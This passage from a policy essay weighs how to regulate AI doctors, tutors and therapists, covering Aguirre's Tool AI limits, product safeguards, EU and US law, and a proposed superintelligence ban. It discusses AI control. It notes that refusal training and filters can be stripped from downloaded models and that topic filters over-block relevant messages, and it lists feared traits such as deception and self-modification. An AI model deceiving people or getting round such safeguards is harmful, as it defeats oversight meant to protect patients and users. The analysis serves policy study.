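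The benefits on their list, such as new cures, driverless cars and automated factories, involve little conversation. This makes the proposal easier to defend, but the list omits the services this argument is about. A better anxiety drug is worth having, but it doesn't give the woman whose brother has made partner a way to talk about Christmas. If step 3 is right, a society that permitted only narrow models would lose good AI therapists and most AI doctors, but keep rule-based algebra tutors and systems like MYCIN for professional use.

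The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a less restrictive proposal in *Engineering the future* (2025). He would forbid systems that fully combine autonomy, generality and very high ability. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person (highly able). He thinks systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and need serious management.

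Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI", which includes intelligent, general "oracles" that only answer questions, and general systems about as capable as people but no more so. Developers could also combine several components into a broader system, provided people could follow what it was doing.

A conversational doctor would probably be allowed, depending on how it worked. Google's AMIE is a convenient test case:

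| Property | AMIE in the Boston clinic | A version that would raise more concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | High, since it ran on the general model Gemini 2.5 | The same |
| Ability | Similar to the clinic's doctors in overall quality of diagnoses and plans | Far better than any doctor |
| Autonomy | Low, since it took histories and discussed diagnoses while a doctor watched | Orders tests, changes doses and follows patients for months without approval |

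AMIE has generality, a fairly high level of ability and little autonomy, so it falls outside the forbidden area. An AI doctor in the right-hand column would be much closer to it, though if it could act only on one clinic's prescriptions, it would still have less autonomy than the systems Aguirre mainly has in mind. Free conversation requires generality but not the other two properties, which is the useful point for step 4. An AI tutor or therapist needs even less power to act than an AI doctor.

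This answer is less reassuring if the limit applies to the model rather than the product. The Gemini model inside AMIE remained just as general and capable when a clinic used it to take patient histories. Another company could connect the same model to a browser, a bank account and a programming environment, and let it work unattended. A rule about products would permit the clinic's system and prohibit the other company's, but a rule about models would have to treat them alike.

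Aguirre also wants guarantees of control. People should make the important decisions, and where a system does act alone, its developers should be able to give the probability of a failure and a reason to believe the number. That standard is hard to meet for conversation, because even if *n* similar conversations pass without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Supervisors did not have to stop any of AMIE's conversations with 100 patients, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, with patients like those who would use the service.

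Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can eventually do better than counting. It may do so for limits on what a system can do. For example, a programmer could prove that the software around a model never sends a prescription to a pharmacy without a doctor's signature, because that property concerns a short piece of ordinary code. But nobody knows how to define good advice for a frightened man precisely enough to prove that a model gives it.

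He thinks society would lose surprisingly little without AGI, partly because we already have nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who need good tools more than replacements. That is reasonable for research but too optimistic for services. The usual case for AI doctors and tutors is that many people cannot get enough time with a human one, and a tool for professionals does not help someone who has no access to a professional. However, his own limit seems to leave room for these services.

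### How products limit a general model

Companies restrict what people can do with a general model in four main ways, often all at once.

*Instructions* are text that the company places before the conversation, for example telling the model to help people with diabetes and decline other requests. The model reads them along with the patient's message. They don't change the model itself, but its training makes it likely to follow them.

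*Topic filters*, like those in the generative version of Woebot, are separate programs that check the user's messages, the model's replies, or both. They don't change the model either.

*Fine-tuning* changes the model's parameters. A developer can train the model on examples of polite refusals until it declines nearly everything outside diabetes care. This mostly teaches the model when to use what it knows. Someone with a copy of the model can train it further, which may bring the old behaviour back.

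*Restricted tools* do limit the actions an assistant can take, because the restriction is enforced outside the model. The company can give the assistant permission to read one patient's glucose measurements and nothing else.

Filtering the training data has a more lasting effect than training a model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, whereas a model trained to refuse still has it.

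How much this matters depends on the risk. Instructions and a filter will stop most attempts by a pupil to get her tutor to write her essay, and the failures are not very serious. They do nothing against a criminal who steals the model, because the thief gets the model without them. Aguirre makes a similar point about models that developers release for anyone to download and modify, since users can then strip out most of the built-in protections, and he would restrict what developers may publish. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own machines may need such a model, so a strict rule would have a drawback for medicine, though a small medical model is presumably less dangerous to publish than the strongest general ones.

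Limits on topics also conflict with step 2, because a filter that blocks everything unrelated to diabetes may block remarks the assistant needs. Suppose that, of 1,000 messages, 10 are requests the product should refuse and 50 contain an outside remark that matters, such as a new night shift or a religious fast. If the filter blocks 90% of those requests and mistakenly blocks 20% of those remarks, it blocks 9 requests and 10 remarks. More than half of these blocked messages should have reached the assistant. A stricter filter would probably make this worse.

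A better design lets the patient talk about anything and filters only the assistant's replies, checking that they are about her diabetes. If she mentions her tax return, the assistant can take in that she has been up until two every morning finishing it and has been eating biscuits. The assistant keeps the general understanding the service needs but can no longer help with most unrelated tasks. Some unrelated requests would still get through, since a patient might claim they were relevant to her diabetes, but a patient who wants free tax advice has easier ways to get it.

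The narrow purpose of a product such as OpenEvidence therefore tells an outsider little about the model inside it.

### Rules about purpose

Medical-device law mainly regulates a system's permitted uses. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The label, instructions and advertising are evidence of that intention. General-purpose software does not become a medical device just because somebody uses it in a hospital. US law relies on a similar idea, "intended use", and exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can review the basis for its advice themselves.

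The same general model can therefore be regulated as part of a medical device in one product and not in another. A company that sells the diabetes assistant as a way to adjust insulin doses has to show that the assistant is safe for that purpose, but a company that offers a general chatbot and makes no medical claims may not have to, even though people will ask the chatbot about insulin.

Regulating AI products by their stated purpose rewards companies for being vague about it. Woebot's app had a fairly narrow script and trials behind it, and its founder blamed the cost of authorisation for its closure, while general chatbots answer enormous numbers of health questions. A regulator that considers only the stated purpose can end up strictest with the most limited products. Regulating by purpose is still sensible, because the purpose determines what evidence a company should produce, and nobody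 can run a clinical trial of a model for every use a customer might think of.

The EU's AI Act also regulates the model itself. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however the developer puts it on the market. Developers of such models have to document them and give information to the companies that build products on them. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer also has to test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

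A separate part of the Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Medical software counts as high-risk if an outside body has to certify it as a device. Some education systems also count as high-risk, including those that evaluate what pupils have learned and use the results to steer their learning. Many AI tutors fit this description, including rule-based ones. The duties for high-risk systems start later than those for general models, and for medical devices they had not begun by December 2026.

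The diabetes assistant would fall under both parts. The developer of the general model is responsible for its generality and ability, and the company that adapts it for patients is responsible for the medical use. This division describes scope-limited products better than a single label, "narrow" or "general". The division does not restrict a system's power to act in itself, although autonomy can matter when the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk.

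Some US states have directly regulated the use of AI in therapy. An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 forbids anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for administrative work, and for some other support if the client consents, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. A Nevada law passed the same year forbids companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental healthcare. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but requires that users be told they are talking to a machine and regulates how their data is used.

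Illinois's law restricts the service, so a company could not avoid it by building a narrower model. Such a law is harder to apply to a general chatbot that does not claim to offer therapy, even if its users treat it as a therapist. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, ordinary ChatGPT did about as well as a purpose-built therapy app, so the distinction may matter less to users than it does legally.

### A ban based on what a model could do

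Unlike medical-device law, which regulates products by their intended purpose, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would regulate systems by what they can do, whatever their purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set a lower bar by including systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference matters for AI doctors because the outline might have covered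 a general model about as able as a person, which Aguirre would allow. Since the outline included easily modified systems, a company also could not have defended itself by saying it had wrapped its model in a filter.

The bill would separately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure the EU uses. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and federal approval for each system before deploying it.

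A useful medical model could fall below that line. A common rule of thumb is that

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text.

Training a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the larger MedGemma, on 14 trillion tokens of text would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. This supports Casar's assurance, in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the larger MedGemma scored far below GPT-5.2 on the real cases that Yan and colleagues collected, so patients would be worse off if developers could use only smaller models, at least until those models improved.

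The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the bill on these grounds. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues in *sanders casar ai ban would sacrifice american innovation competitiveness* (2026) that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs from AI, so Castro and Casar disagree about how capable a system must be to produce them. Most AI doctors, tutors and therapists would presumably need less capability than systems that do new science.

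The broadest part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one is enough to make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside a company. They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
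- deceive people;
- modify its own functions.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's sponsors attribute two of these traits, automating research and hacking, to current models in their press release. Read literally, the bill would therefore ban the strongest AI now in use. This would presumably include a clinic's assistant built on one of those models, even if patients had only ever asked it about insulin.

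The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and its chances are poor. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported on the day the bill was introduced that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. In November, Casar suggested following it with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. Reason reports that he thought the skinny bill might attract some Republican support.

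A law against only AI that can do AI research would affect the services much less, because no patient or pupil needs an assistant with that ability. The same is true of hacking and designing weapons. Sanders and Casar's outline would have the new agency supervise the removal of some dangerous abilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing abilities from a finished model is hard, but O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out from the start without harming general understanding.

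Deception is a harder case. To mislead someone, a system has to work out what that person believes and how a remark would change it. A therapist uses the same understanding to find words a client can accept, and a tutor uses it to see why a wrong answer looked right to a pupil. Developers can train a model to be honest, and regulators can test whether it is, but a model with no capacity to deceive would probably be a poor therapist.
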